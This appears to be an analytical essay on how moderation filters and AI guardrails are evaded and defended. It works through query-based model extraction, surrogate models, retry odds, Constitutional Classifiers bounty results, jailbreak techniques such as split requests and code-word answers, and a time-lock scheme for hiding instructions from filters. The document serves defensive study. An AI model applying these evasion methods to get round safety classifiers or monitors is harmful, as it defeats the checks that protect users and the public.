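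The example closest to content moderation is Facebook's spam detection. It has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. Because the result depends on more than one layer and comes with a delay, a spammer whose post disappears cannot easily tell what triggered the removal. A surrogate of one classifier would also imitate only part of the system.

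The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. At the end of their conference talk, the team asked again whether real attackers compute gradients and said they could not yet prove the answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites the paper's claim to argue against expensive defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also mentions doubts about whether attackers compute gradients, and considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best result. Neither argument is based on new observations of attackers.

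### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Apruzzese and colleagues describe an abuser who trained a surrogate of a moderation filter. But a platform would normally have no way of knowing about a surrogate trained on public data, because it receives only the finished post, and a misspelling that software found with gradients looks like one that a person typed. Police might discover a surrogate on a seized computer. A platform that did notice one might prefer not to disclose it.

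Suppose that $n$ abusers use surrogates and that each has an independent chance $q$ of appearing in a public report. The probability that no report appears is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ were 1%, an invented figure, there would be a 60% chance that none of 50 such abusers was reported. With about 300 abusers, that chance would fall to 5%. A lack of reports is therefore evidence against widespread use, but very little evidence against occasional use.

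A better reason to think that surrogate models were rare is that spammers who can get pictures past commercial detectors with noise and stickers gain little from training one. This reasoning is weaker where a filter catches these simple tricks, or where a single success is valuable enough to justify days of work.

The observations also predate abusers' ability to ask a capable language model to rewrite a text until it passed. The pornographic images date from 2018 and the phishing pages from 2022. In the EvoHarmBench tests, a cooperative model's rewrites usually got past even the strongest moderator. Someone with access to such a model has a new way to evade text filters, without needing gradients or a surrogate model.

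## What the cases share and what unlimited queries add

Outsiders have often got past a filter without learning how it decides. Spammers on Baidu Tieba disguised their pictures with noise and stickers, and Rando and colleagues found that evading Stable Diffusion's filter did not require knowing its hidden list of concepts. The table compares the main cases.

| Filter | What outsiders could see | Surrogate | Queries or cost | What they learned | Evasion |
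|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Code, vectors and thresholds | None | A minute of computing, under $1 | 15 of 17 concepts exactly | Yes, without the list |
| Copilot's word list | Hashed words and the hash function | None | Computing time only | Probably every ordinary word | Not tested |
| NeuralHash | The hash function, but not the database | The extracted network itself | Computing time only | The fingerprint of any photo | Forced false matches on a copy |
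| Perspective, 2017 | Scores | None | Edits by hand, number unknown | Some misspellings that work | Yes, on nine comments |
| Perspective, 2019 | Public training data | Trained on public comments | No queries before the final test | Nothing directly | 42% of labels changed |
| OpenAI's text-moderation-007 | Scores and flags | None | 2,000 requests | A suffix that works on most texts | 99.2% of strings passed |
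| Open guardrails in test chatbots | Refusals | The downloaded original | 50 prompts per candidate and position | Which guardrail the chatbot uses | Not tested |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 | Answers and grades | Llama 3.1, trained on them | Under $85 | An imitation of the chatbot | Not tested |
| WeChat's image filter | Whether a picture appears | None trained; Qzone as a stand-in | About one picture a minute | Parts of the method | Yes |

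Outsiders recovered most of the rule when a company had shipped the filter's files. Citizen Lab also worked out parts of WeChat's rule, although it could see only whether a picture appeared. Tencent had built that filter partly from standard components, so the team had only a few candidates to test for the hash function and the greyscale conversion. Identifying open guardrails was also feasible because the outsider had only four candidates to tell apart.

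Yao and colleagues imitated the behaviour of whole chatbots without learning what rule the guardrails apply. Hayase and colleagues learned almost nothing about how OpenAI's model decides, yet they report the highest success rate in the table. The rates are not strictly comparable, because each team chose its own texts and definition of success, but they don't suggest that evasion requires knowing the rule.

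Copying a model first can still save queries for someone who wants many results. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model trained on photos of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct those faces by querying the model, but it needed about 20,600 queries for one face and would have needed about 800,000 for all 40. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, about as many as reconstructing two faces, and the team could then reconstruct all 40 on its own computer. An evader may therefore do better to work directly against the live filter for two or three messages, but to build a copy for thousands.

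### Copying a linear filter from its scores

How many queries a copy takes depends on the type of filter and on what it returns. The easiest case is a linear filter that returns exact scores. Suppose it is a logistic regression, the type that Tramèr and colleagues copied from commercial services, and describes each input $x$ by 512 features. The 512 weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret, which makes 513 unknowns. Each score $s(x)$ gives one linear equation in them:

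$$\ln\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta.$$

If the attacker can set the features freely, an input whose features are all 0 gives $\beta$. Changing the first feature to 1 gives $w_1+\beta$, and subtracting $\beta$ leaves $w_1$. Repeating this for each feature takes 513 queries in total. Any other 513 inputs also work if their equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Fewer queries are not enough, because 512 equations cannot determine 513 unknowns.

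The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The amount of data the operator trained the filter on makes no difference. Tramèr and colleagues copied simple two-class models this way with an average of 41 queries, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time.

Rounding the scores helps the operator only a little. A score of 0.50, rounded to two decimals, still means that $w\cdot x+\beta$ is within 0.02 of zero. A score of 0.99 means only that it is between 4.2 and 5.3, so an attacker learns more from inputs with middling scores. In tests on similar models with more than two classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the copies. Rounding to two or three made them worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

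### Copying it from labels

A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" gives much less information per query, but an attacker can still find the boundary between the two. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one allowed input and tests the point halfway between them. If the filter blocks that point, the boundary lies between it and the allowed input; otherwise, it lies in the other half. The attacker then repeats the test on the half that contains the boundary. After $n$ steps, the remaining interval is $1/2^n$ of the original distance, so 20 steps locate the boundary to about one part in a million.

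Each boundary point $p$ gives an equation

$$w\cdot p+\beta'=0,$$

where $\beta'$ combines the constant with the filter's threshold. Multiplying $w$ and $\beta'$ by the same positive number does not change any label, so only their ratios matter, and 512 suitable boundary points are enough to determine them. At 20 queries each, this takes 10,240 queries. No method that relies on labels could do much better at this precision, because 512 ratios with 20 binary digits each contain 10,240 digits, and each label reveals at most one.

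Real attacks need many more queries than there are unknowns. The label-only method that Tramèr and colleagues tested on their two-class models took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 per unknown. At that rate, the filter with 513 unknowns would need about 25,700. Another method, which trains a copy on the labels and then queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain, took 827 queries, or about 20 per unknown, but its copies were imperfect, agreeing with the target on just over 99% of inputs.

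Hiding the scores therefore raises the number of queries an attacker needs from 513 to between 10,000 and 26,000. The increase matters if the operator limits each person to 1,000 queries, but not if there is no limit.

### Evading a spam filter with labels alone

The label-only method comes from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), where the goal was to evade a filter rather than copy it. They studied a spammer who wants to change an ideal message as little as possible, since a disguised advertisement sells less. They asked whether the spammer could find the least-altered version that passes in a reasonable number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

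For a linear filter with continuous features, the easiest evasion changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it, so approximate weights are enough to find it.

Spam filters usually have yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a certain word, which make the filter much harder to copy. A word with a tiny weight changes the label only if the other words bring the message's score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Nobody knows a method that solves that problem quickly in every case. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a word ever affects the label is this hard.

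Evasion is still feasible. Their method gradually makes a legitimate email more like the spam message, keeping only versions that pass the filter. It also tries to replace two remaining differences from the spam message with one. When neither step helps any more, the result has at most twice as many changes from the spam message as the best possible version, if all changes count equally.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters with almost 290,000 features, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In some tests the simulated spammer could change up to 23,000 dictionary words, and in others only 1,000 of them. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the median solution changed between 10 and 34 words. More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

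Even the highest median number of queries is lower than the number of weights in the filter, so the spammer could not have determined every weight, even from exact scores, but still found a message that passed. When the spammer used the 1,000 most common words instead of the full dictionary, the median on one filter fell from 261,000 queries to 25,000, while the number of changed words rose only from 23 to 34.

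These figures exclude runs in which the method never found a word that changed the label (16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other). The worst run took almost 6.5 million queries. Lowd and Meek also counted every changed word equally, although deleting the product's name would hurt a spammer more than deleting "the".

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to filters with curved boundaries, as long as the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex region, meaning the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. In general, an attacker cannot efficiently copy such a filter, but can still find an almost optimal evasion with a reasonable number of queries, without learning large parts of the filter's rule.

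### Why text and deep networks are different

The calculation with 10,240 queries applies only if the attacker can submit any combination of features, which is rarely possible with text. There is no message halfway between one that contains an insult and one that does not, so the halving procedure has nothing to test. If the filter converts the text into an embedding, the features are continuous, but the attacker controls them only indirectly, by choosing the text.

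This is less of an obstacle if the operator uses a public embedding model, because the attacker can then compute the embeddings of ordinary texts and look up their scores. If the rest of the filter is linear and the embedding has 512 numbers, 513 texts with independent embeddings are enough. With labels alone, halving still fails, but the attacker can train a copy on the labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that this worked about as well when the service computed the features itself. They tested linear models on simple tables of data, not text, but they expected the usual ways of turning text into features to be easy to reverse-engineer.

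Deep networks cause a different problem because their boundary is not a single flat surface. The line between a blocked and an allowed input may cross it several times, and repeatedly halving that line finds only one crossing. An attacker who locates one part of the boundary also learns little about the rest. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for neural networks, searching near the boundary was hardly better than sending random queries.

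The number of unknowns grows too. A small network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, even when it returned exact scores. At the same rate of five queries per unknown, a guardrail with eight billion parameters would need 40 billion queries, which would take about 300 years at 250 a minute. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a later review that shares its main title with Lowd and Meek's paper, warns that large networks may require orders of magnitude more queries.

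This extrapolation applies to near-perfect copies trained from scratch. An attacker who starts with a pretrained language model already has most of what a text filter needs, which is why He, Lyu and colleagues could imitate BERT classifiers for a few hundred dollars at most. An outsider therefore cannot realistically recover a modern guardrail exactly, but can cheaply build a rough imitation.

### Trying until something passes

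An evader can also do without a copy and simply keep trying. Suppose that a filter misses a share $p$ of forbidden inputs and that the evader submits $n$ variants of a message. If the variants are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Even if a filter misses only 1% of variants, an evader has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 459.

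| Share of variants missed | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |

If the filter's miss rate falls to a tenth, the evader needs about ten times as many tries. Even 4,603 tries would fit within the 5,000 requests a day that OpenAI has allowed free accounts to make to its moderation endpoint. An operator who considers only the miss rate may therefore greatly overestimate how well the filter protects against a persistent person.

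The formula fits best when the variants are random. An image generator uses a new random seed for each picture, so repeating the same prompt gives independent attempts. In the example from Rando and colleagues where about half of the images passed, seven attempts would give a 99% chance that at least one passes.

A filter's errors on variants of the same text are seldom independent. If a filter misses 2% of the variants of half of all messages and catches every variant of the other half, its average miss rate is still 1%, but no number of tries can raise the overall success rate above 50%. In the extreme case, 1% of messages always pass and the rest never do, so repetition is useless. Gil and colleagues achieved a 42% success rate on Perspective with one altered version per comment. Three independent versions would raise it to 80%, but a comment that Perspective still flags after one set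 of edits may well resist others.

Dependence between tries can also help the evader. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, could reuse misspellings from one comment to the next. A search guided by scores improves with each step, whereas the formula assumes that every try is as likely to fail as the one before. How well a guided search works may depend on where it starts. Hayase and colleagues used a related attack to make a language model write chosen harmful sentences, and succeeded with most targets from a carefully chosen start but with only 2 of 20 from a random one.

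The formula also holds only if every variant keeps its forbidden meaning. Suppose 2% of the variants have become harmless and the filter correctly allows all of them, while it misses 1% of the rest. Two thirds of the variants that pass would then be harmless. The evader would need only slightly more tries than before to get a forbidden variant through, but a program that stops at the first variant to pass would usually stop at a harmless one, so someone has to read the results.

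Finally, the evader has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. A lone WeChat user always sees their own pictures, so they could try 459 variants without knowing whether any had passed. A spammer may not need to know, because posting every variant is enough to get some through.

### Why high fidelity can miss the errors that matter

A surrogate could reduce the number of tries by predicting which variants will pass, but fidelity is a poor measure of how well it does this. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of 10,000 messages violate the policy, and the target wrongly allows 10 of the violations. Two surrogates label the harmless messages exactly as the target does but differ on the violations.

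| | Strict surrogate | Lax surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled like the target | 9,990 | 9,960 |
| Fidelity | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Violating messages that the surrogate allows | 0 | 50 |
| Of these, messages that the target also allows | 0 | 10 |

The strict surrogate has higher fidelity but is useless to an evader because it blocks every violation, including the 10 that the target wrongly allows. The lax surrogate disagrees with the target four times as often, but one in five of the violations it allows also passes the target, compared with one in 100 violations picked at random.

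The choice of test inputs adds to the problem. Tramèr and colleagues compared their copies with the targets on ordinary data and on random inputs from the full range of possible values. One copy of a small network agreed with the target on 98.2% of the ordinary data but only 94.3% of the random inputs. The team found similar gaps for other models and suggested that ordinary inputs mostly lie far from the boundary, where a copy is unlikely to err. Evaders, however, look for inputs close to the boundary.

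A small test also contains too few errors to compare. Yao and colleagues tested their surrogates on 400 jailbreak prompts. If half of these were malicious and a guardrail missed 1% of those, there would be only two misses. Even measuring fidelity on each prompt would have shown almost nothing about whether the surrogates shared the guardrails' mistakes.

Oliynyk and colleagues therefore list transferability as a separate measure. It is the share of the surrogate's adversarial examples that also fool the target, which is what an evader needs to know. They recommend reporting accuracy and fidelity as well, because many papers on such attacks measure only transferability, which does not show how much of the model the attacker has stolen.

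Even a defence that prevented all transfer would not stop a search on the live filter, as Hayase and colleagues point out.

### Tests that nobody sees

All these methods become easier when the filter runs on the attacker's own machine. The attacker needs no surrogate and can read the exact scores even if the product shows only a label. Rando and colleagues published a notebook in which anyone can test a picture on Stable Diffusion's filter and see which concepts it matched. The notebook can help developers understand why a picture was wrongly blocked, but it is equally useful for working out which part of a picture to change to evade the filter.

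Computing time is then the only limit on the number of tests. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a seven-billion-parameter language model that took about 0.4 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 459 tries take about three minutes, and a search the size of the one for OpenAI's suffix (64,000 classifications) takes about seven hours. Latent Guard would need about a minute for the same search.

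A local filter also provides gradients, but these may matter less than the unlimited tests. Hayase and colleagues improved an established gradient-based attack on an open language model so that it needed about half as many queries. When they removed the gradients from their improved version, it still beat the original attack by about 30%. They were trying to make the model produce chosen text, so the advantage could be different for a filter.

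An attacker who tests messages on OpenAI's public endpoint is less hidden, because OpenAI receives every attempt and could look for suspicious patterns. With a downloaded guardrail such as Llama Guard, neither the developer nor the website receives anything until the attacker sends the finished message.

The developer also loses a source of training data, because failed attempts on an attacker's own computer never appear in the developer's traffic. Retraining the filter may make an attacker's findings obsolete, a possibility that Lowd and Meek left open for spam filters. But if the new version ships to users, attackers can download it and repeat their tests the day it is released.

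## Defences against repeated probing

An operator that runs a filter on its own servers can limit how often outsiders query it, reveal less in each answer, or look for people who seem to be testing it. These measures also affect honest users, who far outnumber the people probing the filter, and they don't help with a filter that people have downloaded.

### Limits on queries and answers

A rate limit usually applies to an account, so an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. At the rate Tramèr and colleagues measured, copying a linear filter with 513 unknowns from its labels takes about 25,700 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, the attacker needs 26 accounts. If each account cost $1, the limit would add $26 to the cost of the attack, and if each cost $100, it would add $2,600. The protection therefore comes mostly from how hard it is to open an account.

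Tencent made it very hard to open many WeChat accounts by requiring a long-standing user to vouch for each new one. This rule also shuts out honest newcomers who know nobody on the service. Checking identity documents has a similar drawback for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Returning labels instead of scores forces an attacker to send 20 to 50 times as many queries to copy the same linear filter, but developers need scores to set their own thresholds. An operator could compromise by returning a few levels, like the four that Microsoft uses, so that an attacker sees progress only when a text crosses into another level.

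### Random noise

An operator can also add a random number to each score before returning it. Someone probing the filter who sees the score fall slightly can't tell whether their edit helped or the random number was lower.

Averaging removes this protection. Suppose the noise is zero on average, has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent for every query. The average of $n$ answers to the same text then has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To compare two versions whose true scores differ by $\delta$, the searcher submits each one $n$ times. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If $\delta$ is twice as large as this, the comparison comes out right about 98% of the time, which requires

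$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the searcher has to submit each version 200 times. That would exhaust someone who edits comments by hand, but a program may need far fewer repetitions. Hayase and colleagues judged each candidate suffix by its average total score on 20 strings, which already averages out much of the noise. If the noise in the total score were this large, ten repetitions per string would be enough. The search would grow from 64,000 classifications to 640,000, which a free OpenAI account could submit in four days under the limits described earlier.

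Honest users send a message once, so they can't average out the noise. With the same noise and a threshold of 0.8, the filter would wrongly block a message with a true score of 0.75 about 16% of the time. It would also let through a forbidden message with a true score of 0.85 about 16% of the time, so an evader who submitted it ten times unchanged would have an 82% chance of getting it through at least once.

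The operator can avoid these errors by basing the decision on the exact score and altering only the reported score. But the attacker can then ignore the score and rely on the decision. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence against model stealing, points out that an attacker can keep only the most probable label, so alterations that preserve the label give almost no protection against copying from labels. The operator could also derive the noise from the text, so that the same text always gets the same score. However, an attacker could probably get fresh noise by adding a space, and averaging would work again.

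### Detecting a series of queries

Most filters judge each input by itself. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argues that an operator who stores earlier queries can use them to tell when someone is making an adversarial example. The search for OpenAI's suffix would have been easy to spot this way, since it submitted the same 20 strings about 3,200 times each with different endings.

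*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a detector for model extraction. The detector measures the distances between an account's queries, which roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use. Queries that a program generates from one another distort that curve. Juuti and colleagues report that it caught all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives.

An attacker doesn't have to generate queries this way, however. According to *D-ADD*, PRADA works against attacks that build new inputs from old ones, like the one by Papernot, Jha and colleagues, but is insensitive to attacks that copy a model by querying it with ordinary pictures from another public collection. Someone copying a text filter could similarly submit real comments from the internet. To the operator, this would look much like a website checking its visitors' comments.

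*Blacklight* (2020) is meant to catch attackers who query a model repeatedly to find adversarial images. It keeps a compact fingerprint of each query and flags new queries whose fingerprints are too similar. In its tests, it often detected an attack after a handful of queries, while the attack needed several thousand to succeed. Against simulated attackers who learned the exact gradient from every query, it detected all attacks of one type and 81% of another. The paper calls the system highly robust against attackers who adapt to it.

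*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) challenged earlier confidence in detectors that look for similar queries. An attacker who knows about such a detector can vary the queries more, which makes the search less efficient but harder to detect.

The operator can respond by flagging queries that are less similar to each other, but this also flags more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. They note that developers had usually picked the similarity threshold by hand, based on what worked in tests.

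Similar queries are common in honest use of a text filter. Someone who rewrites a comment after a warning, as the operator intended, sends two similar texts. A developer who tests a threshold may send dozens. If attackers spread their queries over many accounts, the operator has to compare queries across accounts, and will find many more harmless ones that are similar by chance.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss an attacker who makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model and submits only the finished example. The 2019 proposal therefore relies on a separate defence against these transfer attacks.

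### Retraining and combining filters

Frequent retraining helps more when the attacker's search takes longer. With a free account, finding the five-token suffix for OpenAI's classifier would take at least eight days. If the operator replaced the classifier every 30 days and the old suffix then stopped working completely, the attacker could use it for at most 22 days. But finding the 20-token suffix would take less than six hours, so monthly retraining would hardly matter. Old adversarial examples may also work on the new version, or at least give the attacker a good place to start.

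Developers also have to recheck their thresholds after each change. Zhu and colleagues found that retraining on the attacks can cause new false positives.

Operators can also use several filters and block an input if any one of them flags it. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of forbidden inputs and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss

$$0.1\times 0.1=1\%$$

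of forbidden inputs and wrongly block $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, of harmless ones. If they make exactly the same errors, the second filter adds nothing but its computing cost. Two classifiers that learned from the same data may be closer to this case, so an operator should choose filters that work in different ways. An attacker who can query each filter separately can also search for an input that passes both, which makes the calculation too optimistic.

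### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic combined several of these ideas in a guardrail meant to withstand weeks of determined probing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this guardrail, which aims to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than block every forbidden answer. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A layperson needs correct instructions for many steps to make such a weapon, so a single answer is of little use.

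The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules that describe allowed and forbidden content. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful prompts and answers. Software then translates them, rewords them, and disguises them with known jailbreaking techniques. To reduce false positives, the team adds harmless texts that contractors collected.

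Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Anthropic can adapt the classifiers to new attacks by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for the attacks to appear in its traffic.

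Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attempt, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

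One participant seemed to have succeeded, but only with the help of a software fault outside the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A filter can therefore fail even when its classifier is right.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for normal use. An improved version blocked more than 95% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, while the unprotected model refused 14%. The improved version required 23.7% more computation. It also raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant.

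In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded with all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The demonstration made some things easier for attackers than they would be in reality. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week.

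### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two main types of attack that still worked. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the chatbot put back together. Others had the chatbot disguise its answer, for example with code words, so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question.

These attacks make the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce capability less.

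The team's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the first version's pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team used a small classifier to check all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The small classifier can produce many false positives because they trigger a second check instead of a refusal.

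If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the cost of such a system is

$$C=c_1+q,$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check and $q$ the share of conversations that get the second. The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed on about 10% of conversations, which gives a cost of 0.43.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula much like a logistic regression that estimates harmfulness from numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and forwarded 5.5% of conversations, so the total fell to about 0.055. This matches the roughly eightfold saving the team reported.

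The probe also improved accuracy. The team tested combinations of filters on about 7,000 earlier attempts to get information about weapons. The probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers did, and their scores were less correlated. This supports combining filters of different types. But the attackers had not designed these attempts to evade the probe, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against attempts designed to do so.

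People then attacked each system directly. The table shows how many attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions, and how much computation each system used relative to the first version.

| System | Successful attacks | Queries | Per million queries | Computing cost | Refusals in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
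| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But its lower rate of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 successes on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and prizes also differed in some of the tests.

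The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but they measured 0.073% for the first version themselves, which makes the reduction about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less often than the final one. The saving in computation is much clearer. If the first version still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, the final one would add less than 1%.

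Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a large classifier. The failure to find one for the final system may therefore partly reflect who was looking and for how long.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that an automated search defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. The search's only feedback was whether the classifier flagged each attempt, so hiding a classifier's scores is not enough to protect even the strongest filters.

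Strong filters still slow attackers down. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, that testers had broken every system they tried. For some models, though, the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributed such gains to developers' work on safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant.

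### Account bans

A search that relies on yes-or-no answers produces many blocked attempts, which an operator can count. Davies and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor overall traffic as well as judge each conversation. Anthropic also suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers.

Suppose 1% of an attacker's attempts pass and the operator bans an account after ten blocked attempts. Each account then has about a 10% chance of getting an attempt through before the ban, so the attacker needs about ten accounts on average. A ban, like a rate limit, is therefore only as effective as the obstacles to opening a new account.

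Bans also require a filter with very few false positives. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless prompts, an honest user who sends 10,000 of them will be blocked 38 times on average. At 0.05%, the average falls to five, but about 3% of such users would still be blocked ten or more times by chance. Some people, such as chemistry teachers, are also likely to be wrongly blocked more often than others. An operator should therefore have someone read the conversations before closing an account. This review takes time, and a ban comes too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

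### One model with two sets of safeguards

Failures of these defences have become more harmful as models have become more capable. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable is generally available, while only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Someone who gets past Fable's filters can therefore use abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted partners.

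With its safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

Fable's filter for cyberattacks follows the design of the second Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate classifier checks what the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. A false positive does less harm when the user still gets an answer, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold. The filter triggered consistently throughout the cybersecurity tests, so Fable's results were nearly the same as the older model's.

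The threshold is strict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which announced the previous pair in June, said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests triggering them would be harmless. Anthropic later acknowledged that many users found the blocking too broad. It expects fewer false positives from Fable 5.1, partly because the new filter allows people to look for flaws in source code. The filter still stops them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often what an attacker does.

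AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that after the June release, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks. Anthropic said that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, since a filter may resist every universal jailbreak its testers try and still miss particular requests.

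For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity and calls evasion "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### Whether a weaker filter can catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that some evasion is unavoidable if the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects. The paper proves that there can be a language model for which no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

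The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its creator can solve quickly. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$. The puzzle is to compute

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$. Without the primes, the only known way is to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. The creator can first reduce the exponent to its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

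For example, let $p=5$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. An outsider squares ten times. The creator divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by $4\times 10=40$, gets a remainder of 24 and computes $2^{24}$. Both get 16 modulo 55. The shortcut saves little here, but with very large primes and a $t$ in the billions, the creator finishes in a moment while an outsider needs hours.

An attacker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, so that it looks like random digits. A program then writes an ordinary prompt, using these digits to make choices it would otherwise make at random, such as whether to write "big" or "large". The finished prompt reads like any other because random digits would have produced the same kind of text.

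The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter can recover the digits too, but it cannot distinguish them from random ones without solving the puzzle, which takes longer than the filter can run. The result holds only if such puzzles have no faster solution for outsiders, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and if harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message. For example, a service that lets users choose from 20 fixed questions would be safe from this attack.

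Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters with more computing power than the model. Harmful prompts can get past these filters, under more common cryptographic assumptions, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a public one. They also show that a filter that rewrites prompts can fail if the hidden message survives the kind of edits it makes.

Checking the answer instead of the prompt doesn't always help either. The team constructs a case in which harmful and harmless answers look the same to any efficient filter, and the harm shows only when someone acts on the answer. They give a more realistic example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers.

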